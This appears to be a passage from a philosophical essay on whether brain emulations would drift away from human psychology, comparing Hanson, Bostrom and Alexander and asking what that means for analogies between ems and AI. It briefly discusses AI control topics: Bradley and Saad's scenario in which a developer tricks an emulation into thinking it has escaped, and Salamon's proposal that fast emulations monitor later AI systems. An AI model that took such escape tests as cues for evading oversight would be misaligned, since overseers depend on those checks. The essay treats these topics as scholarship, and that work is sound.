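An em economy needs less of all three. Ems don't need sex to reproduce. One childhood can supply a whole clan with workers, so em children are rare and most ems have little contact with them. Art is partly a way of showing off, and Hanson expects ems to show off less than we do because they are poorer and already know each other well.

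An inclination wouldn't disappear just because it was useless, though. In animals, an organ that is no longer useful can shrink over many generations as mutations build up. Ems can avoid this decay because software can check that each copy matches the original before running it. The wish to have a child would therefore stay at full strength in every copy until someone gained by weakening it, perhaps because it made ems unhappy or distracted them.

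Some feelings could also become rare even though ems would still be capable of them. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that when an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its owners may go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure the em. Few ems would then stay heartbroken for long, though every copy could still fall in love.

Hanson expects the longest-lasting features to be those that support social interaction, those that embody shared standards and those that humans share with most mammals. Smiling is an example of a shared standard. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* observes that facial expressions seem somewhat arbitrary, yet no known tribe has bred apart from others for long enough to stop smiling. An em that replaced its smile with another signal would gain nothing and confuse everyone it met.

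The systems around ems would help preserve such standards. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson compares the human mind to Microsoft's software in 1990. An engineer who worked on that software could expect their design choices to last as long as other people kept building on them. Similarly, while ems do most of the work, people and ems will keep designing communication, trade and politics to suit human minds.

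Hanson's point about mammals is harder to reconcile with the rest of his list. Sex and parental care are also common to mammals, yet he expects both to be among the first inclinations to weaken. His ordering is consistent only if an old system can be hard to remove but easy to turn down. Antidepressants suggest that this is possible, since they can reduce sexual desire without removing the system that produces it. But fear and attachment to companions are also old, so an owner might be able to turn them down too, even if they are hard to remove.

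### Minds that hire out their thinking

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how ems could lose the capacities that Hanson thinks are safest. In his scenario, some people become "uploads", his word for ems, and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of these minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. The parts may need training before they can communicate. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which puts pressure on the rest to conform.

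An upload can then buy arithmetic when it needs to do its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and let an executive module examine its goals and manage its affairs. Bostrom compares uploads that prefer to do their own thinking to people who grow their own vegetables. These uploads enjoy the work, but they are less efficient, and uploads that outsource their thinking outcompete them over time. *Technology will destroy human nature* treats our inability to outsource all our thinking as another human limit that technology could remove.

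In this scenario, skills go first because they are the easiest to buy. Goals go last because even an executive module has to serve somebody's goals. Hanson expects roughly the opposite, that skills will survive while some of the wants behind them fade.

The surviving minds might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or wholes as complex as a human mind but built on a different plan. Bostrom worries that none of them would be conscious. Most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of its members, and nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of code. An economy made up only of such minds could be rich and technologically advanced but have nobody to benefit from it. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, summarises the economic argument that artificial minds may not be conscious if consciousness isn't the most effective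 way to earn wages.

Nobody knows how to test for consciousness, so an employer couldn't deliberately select against it. It could disappear only as a side effect of some other change. If consciousness depends on how a human brain processes information, an emulation with weaker desires would probably keep it, but one cut down to a rented arithmetic module might not, because so little of the original brain would be left.

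### When play stops paying

Bostrom thinks that even if minds stay whole and conscious, they might lose much of what makes life worth living, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because the tendency to do them helped our ancestors, and he sees no good reason to be confident that it will stay useful. The fittest worker in an upload economy might do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

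Play and art may have survived so far because they advertise qualities that are hard to see. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can afford, and a good joke or a fine poem may likewise be evidence of a quick mind. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that such displays would protect the things we value:

- Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying.
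- An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, which may cost much less than a display. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.
- Some displays are merely wasteful. At Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, chiefs competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth.

This argument is strong for jokes that show off, but jokes also help people get along. Hanson expects em teams under pressure to swear, tease and insult each other, as people in stressful jobs do now. Even if an audit could prove that a colleague is clever, a joke would still be useful for breaking the tension after a bad meeting. If humour survives for this reason, ems might keep the jokes that help a team get along and lose interest in comedy as an art.

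According to *Superintelligence 18*, it also isn't obvious whether ems would be happy working all the time. Employers would probably choose people who like work, and ems would have no injuries to make them miserable, but much depends on whether happiness makes anyone work harder. A commenter argues that ems who care about luxury would lose out to those who don't, if luxury distracts them at all.

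### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom wants to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to go well, but he doesn't predict either outcome. He says we have no strong reason to think competition would favour these outcomes or that it wouldn't. He also accepts that minds like ours might survive as a shrinking minority, and that a single world authority could protect them, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising human-like minds.

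Bostrom's main reservation about outsourcing is close to Hanson's view of the brain. A mathematics module may have to fit the language module it works with, and both may have to fit the executive module. If so, standard parts would hardly work, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The threat to skills therefore depends largely on how modular the brain is, which Hanson and Smigrodzki couldn't settle.

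The order also depends on how hard each task is to hand over. A few digits describe a sum completely, so anyone can pass it to a calculator. An em could pass on a vague worry about a client only by conveying most of what it knew about that client. Even with fast links between minds, ems would probably outsource arithmetic long before they outsourced judgement about people.

### Alexander's spectrum

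Alexander goes further than Bostrom and treats the loss of human traits as likely. In *Book Review*, he describes a spectrum that runs from people today to ems with leisure time, then ems with none, then ems whose owners have suppressed their sexuality and keep their attention fixed on work. Evidence from drugs suggests that these may be among the easier changes to make. The spectrum ends with what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land.

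He illustrates the extreme case with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the batteries' inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company then replaces its staff with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Later, banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Every step is profitable and the economy keeps growing, but it no longer serves anyone's purposes.

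Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one staffed by heavily altered ems. He expects such ems to be "effectively inhuman", and no more likely to fall in love than a car is to eat hay. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he couldn't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era. He also objected that a life centred on work doesn't make someone less human, since most of the people we admire today are workaholics.

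The spectrum combines changes in workers' minds with changes in whom the economy serves, but either could happen without the other. Ordinary human minds could work for companies that serve nobody, and heavily altered ems could grow food for human pensioners, so we can't infer what workers are like from the purpose of their economy.

Losing leisure is also less inevitable than the spectrum suggests. Alexander himself describes a way to provide it. One em spends every day on holiday, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for a day and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but only about 0.1% of the ems are on holiday at any moment. If happy memories improved a day's work by even 1%, the employer would gain more work than it lost to the holidays. Play might then survive mostly as a memory, since nearly all ems would be copies deleted after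 a day's work.

### When an edited em stops being an em

Owners who could alter emulations freely might have little reason to keep whole people. They want more work from less hardware, close attention to the task and fast connections to other computers. An unaltered human brain is poorly suited to all of these because it gets bored, sees through two eyes and communicates at the speed of speech. Owners would also have no ethical duties, and perhaps fewer legal ones, to a worker that isn't a person. So if emulations are malleable enough, owners will prefer machines that use parts or principles of the brain without reproducing anybody. These machines would be brain-inspired AI, and an economy that depended on them would no longer be an em economy.

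In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson expects later software to combine elements of brains and ordinary programs. He thinks this would help human features last longer, because software would inherit more from our minds than it would if ems never existed. But a program that inherits the brain's method of recognising faces may not inherit any interest in the people it recognises.

No obvious line separates an edited em from a brain-inspired AI. A reasonable test is whether knowing the original person still helps to predict what the em will do. If a lawyer's em has been edited to be calm but still argues like her, holds her grudges and remembers her father, it is an edited em. If we could predict its behaviour equally well from its training and job alone, it is a brain-inspired AI, even if every part of it came from her scan. Many cases would fall in between. For example, the lawyer's past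 might predict the em's jokes but not its loyalties.

This boundary can make the human-mind premise look safer than it is. If anything that stops being human no longer counts as an em, then all ems stay human by definition, however few are left. If owners replaced almost all ems within a year, predictions about ems would describe very few of the minds at work.

### The predictions compared

| Trait | Hanson | Bostrom | Alexander | What is at risk |
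|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and romance | Weaker, but demand persists because they help people bond | Could fade, because uploads reproduce by copying | Owners suppress sex almost at once, because they easily can | Human motives |
| Parenting | Weaker, because few ems raise children | Could fade if it no longer helps anyone compete | Ems lose the normal desire for children as the economy strips away human traits | Human motives |
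| Art, play and humour | Less art, but teasing and stories survive in teams | Could fade, because audits replace display | Vanish once ems think only about their task | Human motives |
| Rest and daydreaming | Survive, because they help people work and notice problems | Could give way to constant drudgery | Vanish, because owners control attention and reward | Human motives, and perhaps mechanisms |
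| Sociability | Among the last to go, because other people depend on it | Could fade if friendship stops paying | Vanishes as ems become parts of a machine | Human motives, then mechanisms |
| Language, planning and other big skills | Last, because they are too complex to remove | Could go early, because specialists do them better | No clear prediction | Human mechanisms |
| Consciousness | Stays, because ems think and feel like humans | Could vanish if it doesn't pay | Unsure what it would mean in such ems | Probably human mechanisms |

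Ems could lose much of what the first three rows describe and still be within the human range. Bostrom's outsourcers would fall outside that range, because no living person consists only of something like an arithmetic module.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Hanson describes an era of a year or two, while Bostrom asks where competition might eventually lead. Both could be right if ems first lost some inclinations and their descendants later lost whole skills. Alexander, who expects the changes to start almost immediately, disagrees more directly with Hanson.

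### A test case: sociability

Sociability is a good test because Hanson considers it one of the traits most likely to last, and its value depends on whom an em works with. It includes skills, such as reading a face or judging when to interrupt, and motives, such as enjoying company, wanting approval and missing absent friends.

Both are useful in a team of ems. An em that didn't care what its colleagues thought might not bother to warn them about a mistake.

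Even this motive might narrow, because ems who socialise mostly within their teams would have less use for an interest in strangers. An em could be devoted to five teammates and indifferent to everybody else. The sociologist Steve Fuller suggested in a review that ems might eventually find humans as hard to understand as we find other primates. Hanson agreed that, with enough change, ems could see humans more as we see animals, even if both still spoke the same language.

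Spurs would have less need to be sociable. Many would last only an hour, which isn't long enough to become lonely or make a friend. If a spur spent three minutes of that hour chatting, its employer could save 5% of the spur's time by removing the urge to chat. Hanson expects spurs to interact a lot, so they would still need to be polite and explain themselves, but they wouldn't need to care whether they met again.

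The larger change would come if ems worked mainly with software. Suppose (the figures are invented) that sociability makes an em 10% more productive during the time it spends working with other ems, but costs it 3% of its output overall, through gossip, hurt feelings and worry about its reputation. If *p* is the share of its time spent with other ems, the net gain in percent is:

10*p* − 3

An em that spends 90% of its time with other ems gains 6% from being sociable. At 30% it breaks even, and at 10% it loses 2%. The trait is the same in each case and just as hard to remove, but the loss at 10% gives employers a reason to try removing it.

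Hanson's argument from shared standards would also weaken at that point, because a standard protects a trait only while whoever or whatever the em deals with uses it. A smile has no effect on a payment system, for example. If AI does most skilled work before ems exist, many of an em's colleagues would be AI systems from the start. Language models communicate in ordinary language, so the em would still have to express itself clearly and judge what its listener knew, but it would have less reason to want its colleagues to like it.

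Removing attachment completely might still ruin an em, because attachment is evolutionarily old and closely tied to comfort and fear. Turning it down looks easier, and the result could resemble a living person who prefers to be alone. Social skills would probably outlast social motives, since an em needs to understand an instruction even if it doesn't care who gave it.

If an em stopped wanting company for its own sake, the loss would be hard to see at work. It might still greet its colleagues warmly, remember their birthdays and know when to apologise, but only because these habits helped the team. An observer would learn more by giving it a free afternoon, when it had nothing to gain from company, and seeing whether it looked for any.

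## What is left of the comparison if em minds drift?

How much drift weakens the comparison depends on the argument it is used for. An em that no longer wants company for its own sake is a poor guide to how lonely a copied person would be, but it is still as good a guide as any to what cheap copying would do to wages.

What is left of the comparison also depends on whether the human mind is an assumption of the argument or a prediction. Drift can make a forecast false, because a forecast is about the ems people would really build. It doesn't affect a thought experiment about what would follow if a human mind ran as software, since the mind there is human by assumption.

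### Assuming a human mind and predicting one

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky explicitly assumes that digital people are "just like us", except that they can be copied, run at different speeds and put in virtual environments. *The Age of Em* inspired much of his essay, but he doesn't expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one Hanson describes.

*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* also starts by assuming an em. Humans deserve moral consideration because of their mental states, and an accurate em would reproduce the computation that produces those states. If functionalism is true, meaning that a mind depends on how it processes information rather than what it is made of, the em deserves consideration too, so a biological body can't be a requirement. The essay then looks for similar computation in language models, and cites research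 in which models represented emotions in roughly the pattern psychologists find in people, arranged from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to agitated.

One commenter objects that an em that knew what it was would come to see its pain differently, because it would no longer have a body for the pain to protect. Over time, its attitudes would diverge from the original person's. This would be a problem for a forecast, but the argument requires only an accurate em that exists for a few minutes. The essay describes someone tormenting one em after another for a few minutes each, which would be wrong however short each em's life was.

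If nobody ever built an em, or if owners edited every em within a week of scanning, the argument about moral consideration would be just as good, but a forecast of em society would be worthless.

The replacement argument can work whether or not em minds drift if its second line is treated as a thought experiment. The claim is then that a person's mind would resent being replaced if it could be copied, and nothing that happens to real ems affects this. But such a claim doesn't show how workers in a real em economy would behave.

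Assuming that ems have human minds also leaves us guessing how they would react to being copied, since no human ever has been. Another commenter on the same essay argues that moral consideration is an idea people built from many components, and that it works only in a limited range of cases, which excludes extreme thought experiments. The assumption also becomes a forecast when a writer uses it to predict something. Karnofsky wants to show how technology could transform the actual future, so any of his conclusions that depend on human minds would require real digital people to have human minds.

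### Emma and Antony

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) use the example of an emulation to argue that giving an AI safe goals could easily involve mistreating it, if it can be mistreated at all.

The main example is Emma, whom a company called OpenMind builds around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across the volunteers' brains, so at first her mind barely works. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about another million she can think coherently. OpenMind then spends about ten million more subjective years, or just under two calendar years, testing and adjusting her. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and when it dislikes what she does next, it erases her memory and changes her settings. It also gives her an aversion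 to reflecting on her own values.

Bradley and Saad identify ten possible wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also exploits her work, confines her, limits her abilities and denies her any political voice.

Emma isn't strictly an em, since she doesn't reproduce any particular person, and by the time OpenMind releases her she has been edited about as heavily as a mind could be. Bradley and Saad's argument doesn't require a typical human psychology, and they say they aren't predicting how a typical emulation will be treated. Their story assumes that Emma's mental abilities at least equal a normal adult's and that there is strong scientific evidence she is conscious. If she can suffer, hurting her is wrong however unusual her personality has become.

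A few of the ten wrongs depend on more than that. Bradley and Saad infer that Emma has an interest in political participation because her mind is similar to an ordinary adult's, so that charge would be weaker for an emulation that no longer cared how others governed it. Her confinement seems worse because she says she would prefer to leave.

But editing away her objections might not make the treatment acceptable. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, which joyfully wants to plunge into the sun to collect data. They doubt that creating such a mind is permissible. Emma's case is harder to defend, because OpenMind can't create her with the right desires and has to instil them through the process that needs justifying. So an edit could falsify the prediction that ems will resent being replaced without settling whether replacing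 them is right.

The paper does make some claims about the real world. For example, Bradley and Saad expect companies to avoid paying for good treatment, much as many people buy cheaper meat from animals that suffered more. They also think it would be hard to make an emulation safe without deceiving it. These claims depend on developers' incentives and methods, and would hold for many kinds of mind.

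Drift makes it harder to protect an emulation. OpenMind could watch for brain states that accompany pain in humans and prevent Emma from entering them. But for much of her training, her brain states would be far outside the normal human range, and neuroscientists might not know what they felt like. She might also undergo "alien harms", which humans can't experience or even imagine. This supports Bradley and Saad's conclusion, because the company has to show that it isn't wronging her, which gets harder as she becomes less human.

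They then turn to Antony, an imagined AI system from 2030 that descends from today's language models. They argue that he might be conscious because he has features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, a hub that collects information and broadcasts it to the rest of the system. This argument doesn't depend on his resemblance to Emma, which would be a weak reason for concern on its own. They also note that on some views his desires or agency could matter morally even if he isn't conscious. They don't need to prove any of this, since they think even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would mean that her treatment requires justification.

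So the argument about AI depends less on Emma than it seems to. She makes the possible wrongs easy to recognise. Bradley and Saad also chose an emulation because useful ones aren't imminent, so people have no incentive to discount their interests. People do have that incentive with AI systems they hope to use soon. Both advantages of using Emma would remain even if real ems drifted.

### When a similarity supports a conclusion

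Antony needs his own evidence because sharing some features with Emma doesn't mean he shares the relevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example of counting similarities. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of the same length to.

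The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, if pride makes people resent being replaced, we can infer the same resentment in an em that still has pride, but not in one whose owner has removed its pride.

Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that lightning might also be attracted to metal points. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but the inference was reasonable. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore allows other kinds of connection, such as a statistical one. He requires that the connection be clear in the case we know, and that no critical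 difference would stop it from holding in the new case. Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that the key issue is whether any of the known differences play an essential part in the original connection.

John Norton, the philosopher Bartha is answering, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks we have to judge each analogy by the facts of the case. For ems, the practical advice is much the same. We should work out what produces a given result in humans, then check whether it is also present in an edited em or an AI.

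Losing a similarity can even strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today but more likely to have life, because cold makes life harder to sustain. Similarly, boredom makes ems more like humans but less likely to finish very long projects. An em edited to feel no boredom would therefore better support the conclusion that software minds could finish such projects than an ordinary em would.

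### What each conclusion depends on

Some conclusions about ems depend only on copying, speed or cost. Hanson's argument that copying would drive down wages requires a worker that is cheap to copy and a few copies willing to accept the going rate. Edited ems would probably be more willing to accept it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year, whatever that mind is like. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, considers how digital minds could have extreme moral claims because they can reproduce quickly and exactly. Those claims would require minds that can benefit from what they receive, but not human personalities.

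The conclusion that workers would be restarted from copies saved while rested doesn't belong in this group. Only software can be restarted this way, but doing so is useful only because human brains get tired. Sotala notes that owners might instead edit an upload so that it doesn't feel the effects of boredom and fatigue, and that designers might never build boredom into an AI. If so, we can't infer from ems that an AI workforce must consist of freshly restarted copies.

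Other conclusions hold only if ems keep the relevant human mechanisms. Karnofsky suggests that someone curious about meditation could have a digital copy try it for several years at high speed, then decide whether to take it up. This works only if the copy's brain responds to meditation as the person's brain would. If the copy's owner had already reduced its anxiety, the result could be misleading. If the owner had changed only its taste in music, the result might still be useful. An experimenter could check by giving the same training to edited and unedited copies. We would learn little about AI even from a reliable result, because there is no reason to expect a language model to benefit from meditation.

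Two arguments in *3. Uploading* depend on its claim that uploads would have human desires. The first is that uploads need rights, because they would be upset to be treated as slaves or second-class citizens. The second is that uploads are dangerous, because humans look after their own interests and history suggests that very few people can be trusted with absolute power. An upload that made itself vastly more intelligent could therefore become a tyrant.

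Editing could undermine both claims. An owner might produce ems that accept low status, and someone else might try to produce unselfish ones. A commenter suggests that a desperate humanity could edit and closely monitor an upload to make it safer than an unfamiliar AI. The essay treats this as a harder technical problem than making AI safe, and a political nightmare as well. Either way, anyone trying to show that a heavily edited em is dangerous has to examine its new motives rather than rely on what humans are like.

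| Conclusion | What produces it | What happens if em minds drift |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pushes wages towards the cost of hardware | Copying, plus a few willing workers | Survives, and may become stronger |
| A faster mind gets more done in a year | Speed | Survives |
| Restarting rested copies raises output | Human fatigue | Fails if someone edits out fatigue |
| A copy's response to meditation predicts the original's | Human mechanisms | Survives if the edits left the relevant mechanisms alone |
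| Ems resent being replaced | Human motives | Fails for ems that have lost the motive |
| Hurting an em is wrong | The ability to suffer | Survives while the em can suffer |

The economic conclusions hold up best, but they hardly depend on ems, since economists already apply the same reasoning directly to AI. For these conclusions, ems are mainly a helpful illustration. Comparing ems with AI is most useful for conclusions about how a mind like ours would react to life as software, but drift is most likely to undermine those conclusions.

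### From human to AI in small steps

Someone might hope to save the comparison between humans and AIs by breaking it into smaller steps. A human is very like a new em, a new em is very like a slightly edited one, and an edited em is fairly like an AI. If each pair is similar, perhaps humans and AIs are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed why a comparison through an intermediate case can fail. Jamaica resembled Cuba in location, and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. Ems are in Cuba's position because they resemble humans in their psychology and AI in being software. Both resemblances can be strong even if humans and AI share nothing relevant to the conclusion.

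Similarity can also fade when every link is of the same kind. Suppose we score a human, an em, an edited em, and an AI on a long list of traits, and each mind's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the next mind's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Each set of scores can be drawn as an arrow, and the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. As *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains, the angle across two links is at most the sum of the two separate angles. Applying the cosine to that sum gives the lowest possible correlation, a bound that *When is correlation transitive* derives:

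- Across one link, the correlation is 0.9.
- Across two links, from the human to the edited em, it could be as low as 0.62.
- Across all three, from the human to the AI, it could be as low as 0.22.

With one more edited em in the chain, the lowest possible correlation would be −0.23, so the AI could tend to score low where the human scored high. *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) proves a simpler but looser rule. If we define distance as 1 minus the size of the correlation, the distance across two links is at most twice the sum of their separate distances. Here the limit is 2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4, so the size of the correlation must be at least 0.6.

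These are worst cases, in which every step turns the arrow the same way. If each step's changes are unrelated to the earlier ones, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between the human and the AI is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the three links are each 0.99, the correlation between the ends of the chain is at least 0.91 even in the worst case.

Small edits can add up, though, and as with the speed of drift, much depends on whether they share a direction. Suppose each edit leaves a correlation of 0.9999 with the version before. After 1,000 edits in unrelated directions, the em's correlation with its original would still be about 0.90. If every edit turned the arrow the same way, the correlation could fall to zero after about 111 edits.

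The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows which traits belong on the list or how much each should count. Tversky doubted that distances of this kind are the right way to compare complicated things such as personalities. Even a perfect overall measure could miss what matters. An em could have a correlation of 0.99 with its original and have lost only its resentment at being replaced, or have a correlation of 0.2 and have kept it. So however small or large the overall difference, a particular conclusion holds only if the feature that produces it is present at every link.

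### Relying on ems that haven't changed

A defender of the comparison could restrict it to the first ems, before owners have learned to edit them well. If the scans are accurate, these ems would have human mechanisms and motives, and we could observe how people react when they first find themselves copied instead of guessing.

Evidence from the first ems would cover only a short period and some unusually talented volunteers. Their first reactions might be a poor guide to later ones, even without editing. Someone who is horrified by the first deletion of a copy may be used to it after a hundred. And people who compare ems with AI often want to know about systems that will be in use for years, under owners who keep changing them.

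The comparison could extend further into the future if it were restricted to the least edited ems. Rich ems might refuse to change, or an archive might keep running early scans. Researchers could use these ems as a control group, comparing them with edited copies of the same people to find out what editing had done, including any unintended changes.

Ems rich enough to refuse profitable edits would be less useful for predicting the behaviour of typical ems, which couldn't afford to refuse. Asking these rich ems how workers feel about replacement would be like studying modern employment by interviewing people who live off inherited wealth.

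Choosing less edited ems also involves a trade-off, because editing makes an em more like an AI and less like us.

### Treating drift as evidence

We could try to learn from drift instead of avoiding it. Testing many versions of a mind and copying the most useful would change its traits whether or not it was human, and Sotala expects both uploads and AI systems to be able to experiment on their own copies. This reasoning therefore applies however far em minds drift.

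Ems would still give the comparison a familiar starting point, because we know a lot about what people usually want. If commercial pressure removed a deep human motive from most ems within a few years, that would show that such pressure can overcome a motive that evolution built. We might then expect it to reshape an AI that never had such a motive.

This inference isn't certain, because some AI goals could be harder to change than human ones. It is also little help in predicting the direction of change. Owners might want ems to be less jealous and AI systems to be more cautious, because the two start with different faults.

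The larger problem is that em drift is still only a prediction, since nobody has observed it. Researchers can already measure how retraining changes a language model's character, so AI is currently better evidence about how ems would change than ems are about how AI changes.

### An unstable stage that might still be useful

People who expect ems to change can still want them to exist for a while. Anna Salamon took this view in her 2011 talk at the AGI-11 conference, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2014) describes as joint work with Carl Shulman. She says that emulation is "not a stable state" and that emulated researchers could design artificial general intelligence faster than human ones. She also mentions trial-and-error editing and competition, the pressures that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

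She nevertheless thought that passing through this stage would probably improve the chance of a good outcome. Suppose one side in an arms race is four years ahead and uses its lead to run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed. The researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the other side caught up.

Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, her abstract for the conference, lists three ways in which emulations could help:

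- People could use existing knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions with the right incentives.
- Fast emulations, in many copies, could monitor later and less human AI systems.
- Emulated researchers could do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they could rely more on theory and less on brute force.

Only the first directly requires a human psychology. The other two follow from speed and copying, but fast researchers help only if they still want to make AI safe. In the talk, Salamon says that emulations could in principle improve their own thinking by altering their brains, "although once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". This is a brief remark in a short talk, and she gives no figures for it. But if she is right, editing emulations to think better, which is the most obvious way to get more out of the stage, could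 remove the human psychology that was the reason for trusting it.

The leading side could refuse to edit, at least for a while. If editing would double its researchers' output, they would do half as much work by refusing, but they would still have 4,000 subjective years before the rival had any emulations. Refusing would be much harder for a clan of lawyers who lose their hardware as soon as a competitor undercuts them.

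Even an unedited mind would probably change over 4,000 years. Salamon mentions that people could test an emulation carefully and restart it from the beginning. A project could run each emulated researcher for a few years, then restart the saved copy and give it the previous run's notes. Each new copy would have more to read and might reach different conclusions, but it would start with the original's motives. The plan requires a small group to stay trustworthy until the work is done, which is much easier to meet than a whole em economy keeping a human psychology.

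Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Salamon was least sure whether emulation could come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, arguing that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, since AI developers could use the partial results. Saad once thought emulations might help make AI safe but later became pessimistic, partly because he thinks they are very unlikely to arrive in time.

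Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could build the emulations, which would then help build a more advanced AI. This could still provide thousands of subjective years of human thought. But an AI able to build an em might also be able to edit it well from the first day. There would then be no early period when ems stayed human because nobody knew how to change them.
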